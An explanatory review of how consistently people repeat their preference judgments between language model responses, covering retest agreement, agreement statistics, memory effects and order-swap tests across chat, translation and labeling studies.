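# Within-rater inconsistency in repeated preference judgments of language model responses

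## What it means for one rater to be inconsistent

Within-rater inconsistency occurs when one person's judgments conflict. For example, someone who compares the same two responses twice may pick a different one each time. This matters because developers train and evaluate language models on people's preferences between responses, and an inconsistent rater gives them conflicting data.

A user has a presentation due tomorrow afternoon and asks an assistant when to set aside time to finish it. Response A proposes two blocks of focused work and a short final pass, and suggests starting whenever the user focuses best. Response B puts the first block at noon, because the assistant has a stored note that the user gets most done around then. The question and both responses come from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like assistants to use what they remember about them.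 The participant who compared the responses rated A much better. Suppose that three days later the same person reads both responses again, with no reminder of the earlier choice, and picks B. That second choice is hypothetical but plausible. When ten participants in the study repeated their judgments after three days, they preferred the same response in only 51 of 75 comparisons.

Nobody can tell from the two clicks alone whether one of the answers was a mistake. The user may have been in a hurry the first time. But both responses are decent, and a person could reasonably prefer either one, depending on whether the noon suggestion feels helpful or presumptuous that day.

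### What developers do with the judgments

A preference judgment is a person's statement of which of two responses is better, or a rating of one response. In a pairwise choice the person picks A or B, sometimes with a degree attached, such as "much better" or "slightly better". On a rating scale the person gives a single response a number, say from 1 to 5 or from 0 to 100. Ratings can show that both responses are bad, which a choice between them hides. They also make inconsistency harder to define, since hardly anyone would call 71 one day and 73 the next a change of mind. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, drew the line at 15 points on a 100-point scale. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the practice of training models on such judgments.)

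Some preference judgments come from paid annotators and others from ordinary users. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) describes ChatGPT's comparison mode, which occasionally shows users two responses to their own question and asks them to pick one. Users know better than anyone what they were asking for. But a platform cannot require them to answer twice, so it normally gets one vote per pair and cannot tell whether the user would vote the same way again.

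Developers cannot ask a person about every response a model might produce, so they train a reward model, a second model that takes a question and a response and returns a score. They adjust it until the gap between two scores roughly predicts how often people choose one response over the other, usually with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

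Here r_A and r_B are the two scores. Equal scores give even odds, and if A scores about 1.39 higher, it has an 80% chance of being preferred. The developers then further train the language model to produce responses that score highly. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert calls preference data a proxy signal, which people use because nobody can write down precisely what they want from a response.

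People also use the same kind of vote to evaluate finished assistants. Visitors to the website LMArena compare responses from two anonymous models side by side and vote for the better one. The company's published code, *Arena-Rank*, fits the Bradley–Terry formula to these votes to produce a leaderboard.

An intent-based score measures only how far a response gave the user what they wanted, and it is checked against human judgments. *Evaluating 5W3H Structured Prompting for Intent Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) illustrates the difference from general quality with an essay on molecular genetics that could earn full marks from a standard grader and still fail a user who needed the ideas applied to IT systems. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations*, built an intent-based score from real conversations. They turned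 the messages users sent after receiving a response into 34,876 short criteria, about three per conversation, because a correction or complaint often reveals what the user had hoped for. A language model then graded new responses from 1 to 5 on each criterion, and the researchers compared a sample of its grades with human ones. The human grades came from annotators working from the written criteria, not from the users who had asked the questions.

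### Changed answers, order effects and cycles

For example, a rater is inconsistent if they see the same question and the same pair of responses on another day and pick a different response. Retest agreement, written *a*, is the share of response pairs on which a rater picks the same response the second time.

Order effects come from the arrangement of the task. A position effect is a change in choice caused by where a response appears, left or right, first or second. For example, a rater may favor whichever response is on the left. A sequence effect is a change in judgment caused by the items judged earlier in the session, as when a mediocre response looks good after five terrible ones. A retest can miss a position effect if the layout stays fixed, because a rater who always picks the left response will give the same answer every time. To detect the effect, an experimenter has to swap the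 two responses.

A rater's preferences form a cycle when the rater picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. A cycle can be found without asking about any pair twice, and it remains even if the rater makes the same three choices every time. Cycles are especially a problem for a reward model, because no three scores can satisfy r_A > r_B > r_C > r_A.

Within-rater inconsistency is separate from disagreement between raters. If Ana always picks A and Ben always picks B, they disagree every time, but each is consistent. The literature often blurs the two. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) uses "inconsistent" in its title but is about annotators who contradict one another. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses one term, "human label variation", for differences that arise from an annotator's own uncertainty, ambiguous items, real disagreement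 and questions with several right answers.

In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the causes of disagreement by looking at agreement between raters alongside each rater's agreement with themselves. Raters who disagree with one another but repeat their own answers probably hold different views. If they also change their own answers, the item is more likely to be ambiguous or difficult, or they may not be paying attention. This idea did badly in the team's own test, in which two researchers labeled items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The labels did not explain either kind of agreement. Data for better tests are scarce. The team searched more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers and found 56 that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves.

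### A probability in place of a fixed answer

A flip is less mysterious if one stops assuming that the user carries a single fixed answer. Let the choice probability *p* be the chance that a given person picks a given response from a given pair on any one occasion. Someone who leans toward A without being sure might have p = 0.8. If the two occasions are independent, this person picks A both times with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and B both times with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The chance of the same pick twice is therefore 0.68. In general,

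a = p² + (1 − p)²

This equals 1 when p is 0 or 1 and falls to 0.5 when p is 0.5. Even a rater who chooses one response 80% of the time will give different answers in two judgments of the same pair about one time in three.

Real retests won't match the assumption of independence exactly. A rater who remembers the earlier answer may repeat it, which raises agreement. A rater who has learned something in the meantime may have a new p, which can lower agreement.

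Inferring *p* from *a* is harder, because different patterns of *p* can produce the same *a*. Agreement of 68% fits a rater who has p = 0.8 on every pair, but it also fits one who is certain on 36% of pairs and chooses at random between the two responses on the other 64%, since 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68. A third judgment does not distinguish them, because both would give the same answer all three times on 52% of pairs. Their rates first differ at the fourth judgment, at 41% for the first rater and 44% for the second, and hardly anyone collects four.

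One person's *p* is also easy to confuse with a share of the population, which is what the symbol means in Cai and Li. Suppose 80% of votes go to A. Four people in five might always choose A while the fifth always chooses B, or everyone might choose A 80% of the time. With one vote per person, the two cases look identical, and two randomly chosen people would agree 68% of the time in either. Retest agreement would be 100% in the first case and 68% in the second.

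There is some dispute about what an intermediate *p* means. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that an annotator who chooses A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. They object that the same kind of variability can come from an annotator with no preference, or from one whose answers depend on the wording of the question or the order of the responses, and *p* alone does not distinguish these cases.

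### Measuring agreement

The simplest statistic is percent agreement, and retest agreement is an example of it. Its weakness is that some agreement would happen by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement. P_e is the agreement expected if the two sets of answers were unrelated but each kept its own mix of As and Bs. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement below chance. Researchers mostly compute it between two annotators, but it works just as well for one person's earlier and later answers.

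Here are two people who each judge 100 pairs twice. Both agree with themselves 80% of the time.

| | Both answers equally common | One answer given 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 40 | 80 |
| A, then B | 10 | 10 |
| B, then A | 10 | 10 |
| B, then B | 40 | 0 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | −0.11 |

The person who nearly always answers A would reach 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% agreement by chance, so 80% is slightly worse than chance. The zero in the table shows that this person repeated none of the ten B answers they gave in the earlier round.

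If A and B are screen labels that the experimenter assigns at random, each tends to come up about half the time, so chance agreement is close to 50% and kappa is roughly 2a − 1, where a is the observed agreement. Retest agreement of 68% then gives a kappa of 0.36. Lopsided answers are more of a concern when the categories have meanings, such as "harmful" and "harmless". James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, notes that kappa can then look low even when observed agreement is high, so it makes sense to report both.

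Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha gives almost the same values as kappa for the two people in the table. Its advantage is that it works with any number of raters and with missing answers, and can treat a move from "A much better" to "A slightly better" as a smaller disagreement than a move to "B much better".

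Two sets of grades can rise and fall together without matching, so agreement can look much stronger by one statistic than by another. When Li and colleagues compared their automatic grader with human annotators on 283 criteria, the correlation was 0.963 but kappa was 0.626.

### Repeatable answers and correct ones

All of these statistics concern reliability, which is whether a measurement repeats, rather than validity, which is whether it measures what it is meant to measure. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on evaluating AI, gives the example of a thermometer that is reliable but wrong because it always reads two degrees too high. The user who always clicks left is a worse case, because their answers repeat perfectly under a fixed layout but carry no information about the responses. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which an annotator takes "helpful"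 to mean "informative" when the researchers meant something else. That annotator's answers may be perfectly stable without measuring what the researchers intended.

Satisfaction ratings can likewise fail to reflect success. In *GAUGE* (2026), three annotators rated satisfaction in 150 transcripts of AI agents carrying out tasks. They agreed well (alpha = 0.79), but their ratings carried almost no information about whether the agent had completed the task.

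Researchers use human agreement to estimate how high a score could get. *GAUGE* compares AI judges with a "human-human ceiling", a correlation of 0.85 between different people's ratings of the same transcripts. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* instead compares its reward model, which predicted 72.8% of clear preferences, with the 73.9% retest agreement on choices that participants had originally made strongly. Retest agreement may not be the right limit, because a predictor has to match one answer that could vary, while a retest compares two such answers. But an intent-based score depends on the person who asked the question, and that person may answer differently on another day, so it is unclear how high any score checked against their answer can go.

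## Studies that ask the same person again

The simplest way to find out whether people would make the same preference judgment again is to ask them twice. The most direct attempt so far for choices between language model responses is a small three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

Participants judged responses to questions from their own ChatGPT history. One of three models answered each question twice, once with nine stored facts about the participant and once without them. The participant read the two responses side by side and gave one of five answers: A or B much better, A or B slightly better, or "about the same". The instructions were to judge only by which response they would prefer to receive. Most participants judged around ten pairs.

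The ten raters who came back after three days could not see their earlier answers. They preferred the same response as before in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). In the other 24, they either switched to the other response or no longer had a preference.

### How much the 68% can bear

With 75 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 78%. This is too narrow because it assumes the comparisons are independent, but they came from only ten people, with seven or eight from each. Some people are probably more consistent than others. If results from the same person are even slightly correlated (an intraclass correlation of 0.1 is plausible), the interval widens to about 54% to 82%.

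The researchers counted agreement only when a participant preferred the same response in both sessions, so a participant who moved from "A slightly better" to "about the same" counted as inconsistent. The paper doesn't report how many such cases there were. In the main study, participants answered "about the same" in 148 of 821 judgments, or 18%. If they did so equally often on the repeat, 13 or 14 of the 24 changes were moves to a tie, and participants reversed their preference in only about one comparison in seven.

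The rule is also lopsided because all 75 comparisons started from a stated preference. A person who wavers between "slightly better" and "about the same" can therefore be recorded as losing a preference but never as gaining one.

Other features of the study could push the figure the opposite way. Strong preferences made up 46 of the 75 retested comparisons, or 61%. They seem to have been rarer in the main data, where the researchers kept 291 clear preferences for their model out of 673 judgments that favored one response. If those 291 were all the strong ones, the share was 43%, and a retest with that mix would have given agreement of about 65%. A language model also screened 100 candidate pairs for each participant and kept the 15 in which memory had changed the response most. Pairs of nearly interchangeable responses would probably have produced more changes of mind.

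The 68% figure can still be a good estimate for these people and these pairs, but it may not hold for chat assistants in general.

### Strong and slight preferences

Participants preferred the same response again in 34 of 46 comparisons (73.9%) when they had first called it "much better", and in 17 of 29 (58.6%) when they had first called it "slightly better".

One slight preference in the main data shows how little can separate two responses. A user asked whether to watch "them" in one sitting or over a few evenings. The response without memory covered both options and asked what "them" meant. The response with memory took "them" to mean a film trilogy and recommended one film a night. The user rated the response with memory only slightly better, and could easily have decided on another day that the assistant should have asked.

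The choice probability *p* would explain this pattern. If a person feels only a small difference between two responses, *p* should be close to 0.5 and a retest should often give a different answer. Ignoring ties, and assuming that *p* is the same for every pair in a group, agreement of 58.6% corresponds to a *p* of about 0.71, and agreement of 73.9% to about 0.85. So even when the preference is strong, a person would choose the less-preferred response about one time in seven.

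The evidence that strong preferences are more stable than slight ones is weaker than the percentages suggest. The 95% interval is about 41% to 75% for slight preferences and 60% to 84% for strong ones. If strength had no bearing on stability, a gap at least this wide would still turn up by chance about one time in six. The researchers nevertheless dropped all the slight preferences before training and testing their reward model. That seems reasonable, since it would be surprising if strength made no difference. But it removed more than half of the judgments in which a participant had preferred one response, and it left the model no close cases to learn from.

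### Earlier retests on translations

Machine translation researchers have been asking people to repeat their judgments for much longer. Their tasks resemble judging chatbot responses in that a person reads machine-produced text and says how good it is, or which of two versions is better. But a translation should be faithful to its source text, which leaves less room for taste.

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether people are more reliable when choosing between two translations or when rating one at a time. The question arose after an e-commerce translation system failed to learn from 148,000 star ratings by users, and researchers suspected the ratings were unreliable.

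The team took sentences from German TED talks and had two systems translate them into English. They kept 400 pairs of translations that were close in length but far apart on an automatic quality score. In one source sentence, the speaker calls herself an advocate for patients, which one system translated as "a patient woman". Fourteen university students chose the better translation in each pair or answered "no preference". Sixteen rated the translations one at a time, from 1 to 5. All were fluent in both languages.

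Of the 400 pairs, 100 came up twice. The team split the task into five sections and never repeated a pair within a section, so other translations always came in between. The paper doesn't give the time between sections.

Raters were more consistent on average when choosing (mean within-rater alpha 0.51) than when rating (0.40), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16), and raters in each group varied widely. For a choice between two equally common answers, an alpha of 0.51 corresponds to retest agreement of roughly 75%. This conversion is rough because raters could also answer "no preference", but it places the translation result within the interval for the chat study.

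The team then tried removing inconsistent raters. For the ratings, they first adjusted for each person's tendency to score high or low, which brought agreement between raters to an alpha of 0.28. Dropping everyone with a within-rater alpha below 0.49 raised it to 0.51. For choices, a cutoff of 0.66 raised agreement between raters from 0.24 to 0.39. These increases would be expected, since a person who can't reproduce their own answers is unlikely to match anyone else's.

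However, the filter kept only 8 of the 16 people who rated translations and 5 of the 14 who chose between them. It may also have removed people for the wrong reason. The students said that pairs were hard to judge when the two translations were similar, or similarly bad, and a rater who changes their answer on such a pair may be judging it accurately. Dropping these raters makes the dataset more consistent, but it then represents fewer people.

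In *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020) cited this study as evidence against the common belief that choices are easier to make reliably than ratings. They reported an alpha of 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for choices, which measures agreement between raters after filtering. These figures are easy to confuse with those for raters' agreement with themselves, which are nearly the same but reversed, at 0.40 for ratings and 0.51 for choices. The 2020 paper also pointed out that researchers were already promoting pairwise preferences for summarization and language modeling, although nobody had evaluated how reliable those preferences were.

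A later translation study left a much longer gap, two months, between rounds. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) tested a method in which annotators highlight the errors in a translation, mark each as minor or major, and then score the passage from 0 to 100. They compared it with Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), an established method in which specialists sort errors into categories and a formula turns the errors into a score. For the second round, they asked the same annotators to go through the same documents in the same order.

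People's earlier and later scores agreed poorly. For the new method, the correlation between them was 0.40 by Pearson's measure, which shows how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and 0.15 by Kendall's, which compares only the order in which the scores rank the translations. For MQM, the correlations were 0.19 by Pearson's measure and 0.21 by Kendall's. Kocmi and colleagues write that their method did better on every measure, but by Kendall's measure their annotators were less consistent than the MQM specialists.

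When the MQM specialists repeated the task, only 29% of their error marks overlapped with one they had made before. Carelessness probably explains only some of this. The team had replaced part of some translations with random words, and annotators using the new method scored the intact version above the damaged one 86% of the time. People can apparently spot gross damage without being able to reproduce a fine-grained score.

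For the new method, the correlation between two separate groups of annotators was 0.48, higher than the 0.40 between the same annotators' earlier and later scores. This is hard to explain, because people normally agree with themselves more than with others, as both groups in the 2018 translation study did. The two groups here had different backgrounds and worked at different times, so the comparison isn't clean. Still, it is a reason not to treat one person's retest agreement as an upper limit on the agreement that other people, or a model, could reach.

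### Labeling tasks

Abercrombie and colleagues ran the broadest of these retests, across four tasks. None of them asked for a preference between responses. The annotators labeled text:

- In offensive language detection, they decided whether a message was offensive.
- In sentiment analysis, they called a text positive, negative or objective.
- In textual entailment, they decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither.
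- In anaphora resolution, they decided whether an expression referred to something. The "it" in "it is raining", for example, does not.

Sixteen annotators labeled 50 items for each of four tasks, then labeled the same items again two weeks later. They gave the same label 74.2% of the time overall. Agreement was 80.5% for anaphora, 74.4% for offensive language, 72.6% for entailment and 69.2% for sentiment. These percentages aren't directly comparable because two of the tasks offered two labels and the others offered three, which makes repeating an answer by chance less likely.

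The changes were spread across all the annotators. The least consistent repeated 67.5% of their labels and the most consistent 81.5%. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, had found nearly the same average, 74.5%, for hate speech labels over a similar period and on the same recruitment platform.

The finding that people changed a quarter of their labels can't be generalized to all labels, because the researchers deliberately picked items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, and those are likely to be the hard ones. On the other hand, only 16 of the 30 people who started the first task finished everything, and they may have been more careful than those who left. The study does show that the problem isn't confined to matters of taste. Whether one sentence follows from another is supposed to have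 a right answer, yet people changed theirs about as often as they did on whether a message was offensive.

Results like these are rare. The team searched the computational linguistics literature and found 56 papers, mostly about machine translation. Authors who gave a reason for collecting repeated labels usually cited quality control, and none of them considered that a changed answer might carry information about the item.

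### Experts who grade chatbot answers

Since 2025, a few studies in medicine, where it is common to report whether raters agree with themselves, have asked experts to grade the same chatbot answers again. Self-agreement looks much higher in these studies.

Smyth and Tsichlaki (2026), in *Exploring LLM-based chatbot effectiveness in answering questions*, asked three chatbots 20 questions about the risks and benefits of jaw surgery. A consultant orthodontist scored all 60 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them, and four weeks later scored 20 of them again in a new random order. Cohen's kappa was 0.69 for accuracy, 0.75 for overall quality and 0.80 for the reliability of the information. In *Accuracy of ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini, Claude, and Perplexity*, two reviewers checked six chatbots' answers about nerve pain in the lower back against clinical guidelines,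 and their within-rater kappas ranged from 0.70 to 1.0. These estimates are very uncertain because there were only nine clinical questions. The lowest kappa, 0.70, has a standard error of 0.15, so values from about 0.4 to 1.0 are plausible.

For comparison, 68% agreement on a two-way choice gives a kappa of only 0.36. This difference doesn't show that experts are twice as consistent as users, because the orthodontist was one person working from published scales. The research team had also agreed in advance to give refusals the lowest mark for accuracy and quality, so those cases needed no judgment. More importantly, accuracy has a standard outside the rater's head, unlike a user's preference for one response over another. An intent-based score depends on a judgment more like the user's than the orthodontist's.

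### Memory, learning and real change

Memory can raise retest agreement, and learning or a real change in what the person wants can lower it. A rater with a *p* of 0.8 on every pair would agree with themselves 68% of the time. If they remember their earlier choice on a quarter of the pairs and repeat it, agreement rises to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.68 = 76%. If instead they remember nothing, but their leaning has reversed on a tenth of the pairs, so that *p* has gone from 0.8 to 0.2, they will pick the same response on only 32% of those pairs, and overall agreement falls to 64%.

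Memory and changes in preference can both affect the same retest. If the rater remembers their answers to a tenth of the pairs and their preference has reversed on another tenth, agreement is 67.6%. This is almost exactly what it would be if neither had happened, so a single agreement figure cannot show how much memory or change affected it.

Researchers often give too little information to judge the risk that annotators remember the items. In the review by Abercrombie and colleagues, 15 of the 56 papers did not make clear how much time passed before annotators judged the items again. In most of the others, annotators repeated the items in the same session, when they were most likely to remember them. The longest gap was a year.

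Only two of the papers studied how the time between judgments affects consistency. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) compared ratings repeated after a few minutes to a few days. Li et al. (2010) had people match words to their translations and repeat the task after one week, two weeks or a month. In both studies, consistency fell as the gap grew. This could be because people forgot their earlier answers or because they changed how they judged.

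The direction of the changes is more informative. Random variation should move about as many answers one way as the other, while learning should move them mostly in one direction. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) found changes that were mostly in one direction. Its 25 annotators looked for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in AI-written dialogues about pressure on teenagers. Each person labeled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, and then the original 30 again.

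The mean within-rater alpha was 0.51 for psychologists and communication experts, and 0.39 for the teachers, parents and teenagers. The annotators applied almost the same number of labels in both rounds (1,821 and 1,816) but moved many of them. In the second round they used "liking", a vague category, 25% less often and "labeling", which has a more specific definition, 46% more often. Random slips would not produce such a one-sided shift, which included 15 cases where an annotator replaced "liking" with "labeling".

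It is harder to establish whether the later labels were better. The annotators felt more competent and worked faster. Language models that learned from the later labels were also slightly better at predicting the labels on the other dialogues. With 30 examples, one model's overlap score rose from 0.521 to 0.536. But the same annotators had written those other labels after finishing the first round. If their habits shifted early in that work and then remained stable, the later labels would be easier to match whether or not they were more correct. Agreement between annotators hardly changed, rising from 0.319 to 0.327. The researchers had also held a session after the first round to answer questions, so practice may not explain all of the change. The safest conclusion is that the annotators' use of the categories changed systematically. Some of the apparent inconsistency in this study therefore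 came from the annotators' development. As Markiewicz and colleagues note, perfect agreement between the rounds would have ruled out any gain in competence.

In the chat study, memory was probably the bigger problem. The participants had judged only about ten pairs, all on questions they had once asked, and only three days later they could have remembered their earlier choices even though these were hidden. If some participants did repeat choices from memory, 68% overstates how often they would have reached the same judgment afresh.

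They had less opportunity to learn, since the study gave them no further judging to do between sessions. Their needs may not have changed much either. The questions came from their past chats, so a presentation due "tomorrow" had probably already happened before the first session. But their sense of what they had wanted when they asked could have faded. A better retest would start soon after the person asked the original question, repeat the comparison at several intervals, put many other comparisons in between, and report which way people's preferences changed. No published retest on preferences between model responses has done all of this.

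### The retests compared

The results below use different statistics, so a higher number in one row does not necessarily mean that people were more consistent. Only the top row concerns users' preferences between language model responses.

| Study | Task | Gap | Sample | Agreement with oneself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Choosing between two responses to one's own question | 3 days | 10 people, 75 comparisons | 68.0% (73.9% if first "much better", 58.6% if "slightly better") |
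| Smyth and Tsichlaki | Scoring chatbot answers on jaw surgery | 4 weeks | 1 orthodontist, 20 answers | Kappa 0.69 to 0.80 |
| Kreutzer and colleagues | Choosing between two translations | Not stated; never in the same section | 14 people, 100 repeated pairs | Alpha 0.51 |
| Kreutzer and colleagues | Rating one translation from 1 to 5 | Not stated; never in the same section | 16 people, 200 repeated translations | Alpha 0.40 |
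| Kocmi and colleagues | Marking errors in a translation, then scoring it from 0 to 100 | 2 months | 74 documents, 13 translations of each | Pearson 0.40, Kendall 0.15 |
| Kocmi and colleagues | Sorting translation errors into categories (MQM) | 2 months | The same documents | Pearson 0.19, Kendall 0.21 |
| Abercrombie and colleagues | Labeling offensiveness, sentiment, entailment and anaphora | 2 weeks | 16 people, 50 items per task | 74.2% (69.2% to 80.5% by task) |
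| Markiewicz and colleagues | Labeling techniques of social influence | At least 2 weeks | 25 people, 30 dialogues each | Alpha 0.51 for experts, 0.39 for others |

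## Studies that change the order of presentation

Researchers look for position effects with a swap test. They show a person two responses, later show the same two with their positions reversed, and count how often the person's choice changes. For example, a person who picks response A when it is on the left, then picks response B when A is on the right, has picked the left slot both times.

When a person judges the same pair in both orders and has to choose a winner, there are four possible outcomes: they pick A twice, B twice, the first response shown twice, or the second response shown twice. A tie option adds more outcomes, because someone can prefer a response in one order and call the two equal in the other. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) counts those cases separately from full reversals. It tested AI judges, which reversed their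 verdicts on 24% to 53% of pairs when they had to choose, but counting the cases separately would also help in studies of people.

### Why a swap needs a plain retest beside it

Raters change some of their choices when they judge the same pair again in the same order, so some choices would also change after a swap even if position had no effect. Someone who saw only the swap results might attribute every change to position.

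To separate the two causes, let p₁ be the chance that a person picks A when A comes first, and p₂ the chance when A comes second. The position effect is p₁ − p₂. The person picks the same response before and after a swap with probability p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). In a plain retest, agreement is p₁² + (1 − p₁)² if A comes first both times and p₂² + (1 − p₂)² if it comes second both times. Subtracting the swap agreement from the average of these two leaves something simple:

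average plain agreement − swap agreement = (p₁ − p₂)²

Swapping the order of the responses lowers a rater's self-agreement by the square of the position effect, so a moderate effect is hard to detect. For example, a rater who picks response A 90% of the time when it comes first and 70% when it comes second has a position effect of 20 points. Their self-agreement is 70% when the order stays the same and 66% when it is swapped. An experimenter would need roughly 2,000 repeated pairs in each condition to detect that difference reliably.

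The direction of the changes is much more sensitive to presentation order. The person picks the first slot twice with probability p₁(1 − p₂) and the second slot twice with probability (1 − p₁)p₂, a difference of exactly p₁ − p₂. Here the two probabilities are 27% and 7%, so the difference is the full 20 points.

But the direction of a position effect can be misleading when raters have opposite habits. Suppose Ana and Ben both find two responses equally good, but Ana picks whichever comes first 80% of the time and Ben picks whichever comes second 80% of the time. Together they choose each position equally often, so their pooled answers show no position effect. Yet each picks the same response again only 32% of the time when the order is swapped, compared with 68% when it stays the same.

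| Rater | Picks A when it is first / second | Same response in a plain retest | Same response after a swap | First slot twice | Second slot twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No position effect | 80% / 80% | 68% | 68% | 16% | 16% |
| Moderate lean to the first slot | 90% / 70% | 70% | 66% | 27% | 7% |
| Ana | 80% / 20% | 68% | 32% | 64% | 4% |
| Ben | 20% / 80% | 68% | 32% | 4% | 64% |
| Ana and Ben averaged | 50% / 50% | 68% | 32% | 34% | 34% |

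So a good study would run both tests and report the direction of the changes for each rater.

### Swap tests on people

Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, came closest to a proper swap test of people's preferences between model responses, though they mainly studied AI judges and wanted human judgments for comparison. For each of 25 questions, they made 15 pairs of model answers and added the same pairs in reverse order. Three crowdworkers judged all 30 pairs for each question (75 workers in total), so each worker saw each of the 15 pairs in both orders. The workers had to choose the answer that was more coherent and fitted a reference answer better, and they could not call a tie. They opened the answers one after the other and were told to start with the one in the first slot.

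On average, workers picked the same slot in both orders on 20% of pairs, counting only the slot for which this happened more often. Koo and colleagues did not report the figure for the other slot, so workers could have changed their choice of response on anywhere from 20% to 40% of pairs.

The researchers concluded that people have an order bias too, though a smaller one than AI judges have on average. The 20% doesn't establish that, because it covers only one slot. A worker who chose at random would pick the first slot twice on 25% of pairs and the second slot twice on another 25%. A worker with no position effect who picked one response about 72% of the time, wherever it appeared, would produce 20% for each slot. If the figure for the other slot is also close to 20%, the workers were just inconsistent. If it is close to zero, they had a position effect of about 20 points. The researchers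 probably have this figure, since they must have counted both slots to know which had the higher rate.

*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) reported much steadier judgments. Native speakers of ten Indian languages compared responses from 30 models on their phones, choosing A, B or a tie and recording a spoken reason for each choice. About 2,000 of the 21,690 comparisons repeated another comparison with the two responses in reverse order, and the verdict stayed the same in over 90% of these on average.

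That figure is for verdicts, and three people voted on each comparison. If the researchers compared majority votes, as they probably did, individuals could have been much less consistent. For example, if three people each pick the same response 86% of the time, they will repeat their majority verdict about 90% of the time, but each person will repeat their own choice only 76% of the time. Some comparisons were also easy because certain models wrote gibberish in some of the languages.

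Watts and colleagues don't state whether the same people judged both versions, and there is only a hint that they often did. Annotators agreed with one another on about 70% of comparisons. By a rough calculation that ignores ties, a new group of three with that much disagreement would match the first group's verdict at most 84% of the time.

The result still limits how large a position effect could have been, because ordinary inconsistency and position together changed fewer than one verdict in ten. Each model also appeared equally often as response A and response B, and annotators showed no overall preference for either position. A preference shared by most annotators would have been visible in the overall results, although opposite preferences could have canceled out.

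If the order of responses isn't balanced, a preference for one position is hard to interpret. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), a dataset for training reward models, annotators preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%. The researchers suggested that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that annotators may have favored the response they read last. They did not swap the responses, so they could not tell which explanation was right.

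The annotators had also rated each response separately for helpfulness, and Response 2 got the higher rating in 39.3% of tasks, against 33.9% for Response 1. The second responses could have been better, or the annotators could have favored the later response in their ratings too, since they rated both responses as part of the same task. Randomizing the order would have shown whether they favored the later response without asking anyone to judge a pair twice, because the responses in the two positions would then have been equally good on average.

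Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, left a longer gap before repeating a pair. Eight annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. Each annotator saw three pairs again with the responses in reverse order, after at least 12 other items. They gave the same rating in 16 of 24 repeats for overall similarity, 18 for similarity of form and 19 for similarity of meaning. No rating changed by more than one point.

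With so few repeats, the 95% interval for the 16 of 24 runs from about 47% to 82%. More importantly, the raters were judging similarity, not preference. Similarity doesn't depend on order, and the raters weren't choosing a winner, so a habit of favoring the left response would not affect the ratings. The changed ratings are probably ordinary inconsistency.

As a check, the study included some pairs with the same response on both sides, and annotators gave these the highest similarity rating in 46 of 48 judgments. Identical pairs would be even more informative in a preference study that forced a choice, because a rater who kept choosing the left response could only be going by position.

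### Breaking ties or distorting a preference

A habit of choosing the response on the left is harmless when the two responses are identical, but more serious when it makes someone reject a response they would otherwise have preferred. *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) calls the first case tie-breaking and the second distortion. For an intent-based score, tie-breaking means the recorded winner is no better than the loser, while distortion means the recorded winner can be the response that gave the user less of what they wanted.

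Swapping the order once cannot distinguish a preference too weak to overcome the order effect from no preference at all, because in both cases the person picks the same position twice. Yin and colleagues illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose response A is worth 5 to someone and response B is worth 5.1, but whichever comes first gains 0.2. A wins by 5.2 to 5.1 when it comes first, and B wins by 5.3 to 5 when it does. This person prefers B, but makes the same choices as someone who has no preference and always takes the first response.

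Some randomness in the judgments makes the preference for B detectable. If the value of the first response varies uniformly by up to 0.4 in either direction, B wins 87.5% of the time when it comes first and 37.5% when it comes second, or 62.5% overall. If A and B were worth the same, the first response would still win 75% of the time, but each would win half the time overall. One can therefore test for a preference by asking about the same pair many times, equally often in each order, and checking whether either response wins more than half the time.

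Yin and colleagues could run this test because their subjects were AI models, which can answer the same question dozens of times without remembering it. In eight of twelve color comparisons, the models' order-dependent choices hid a real preference.

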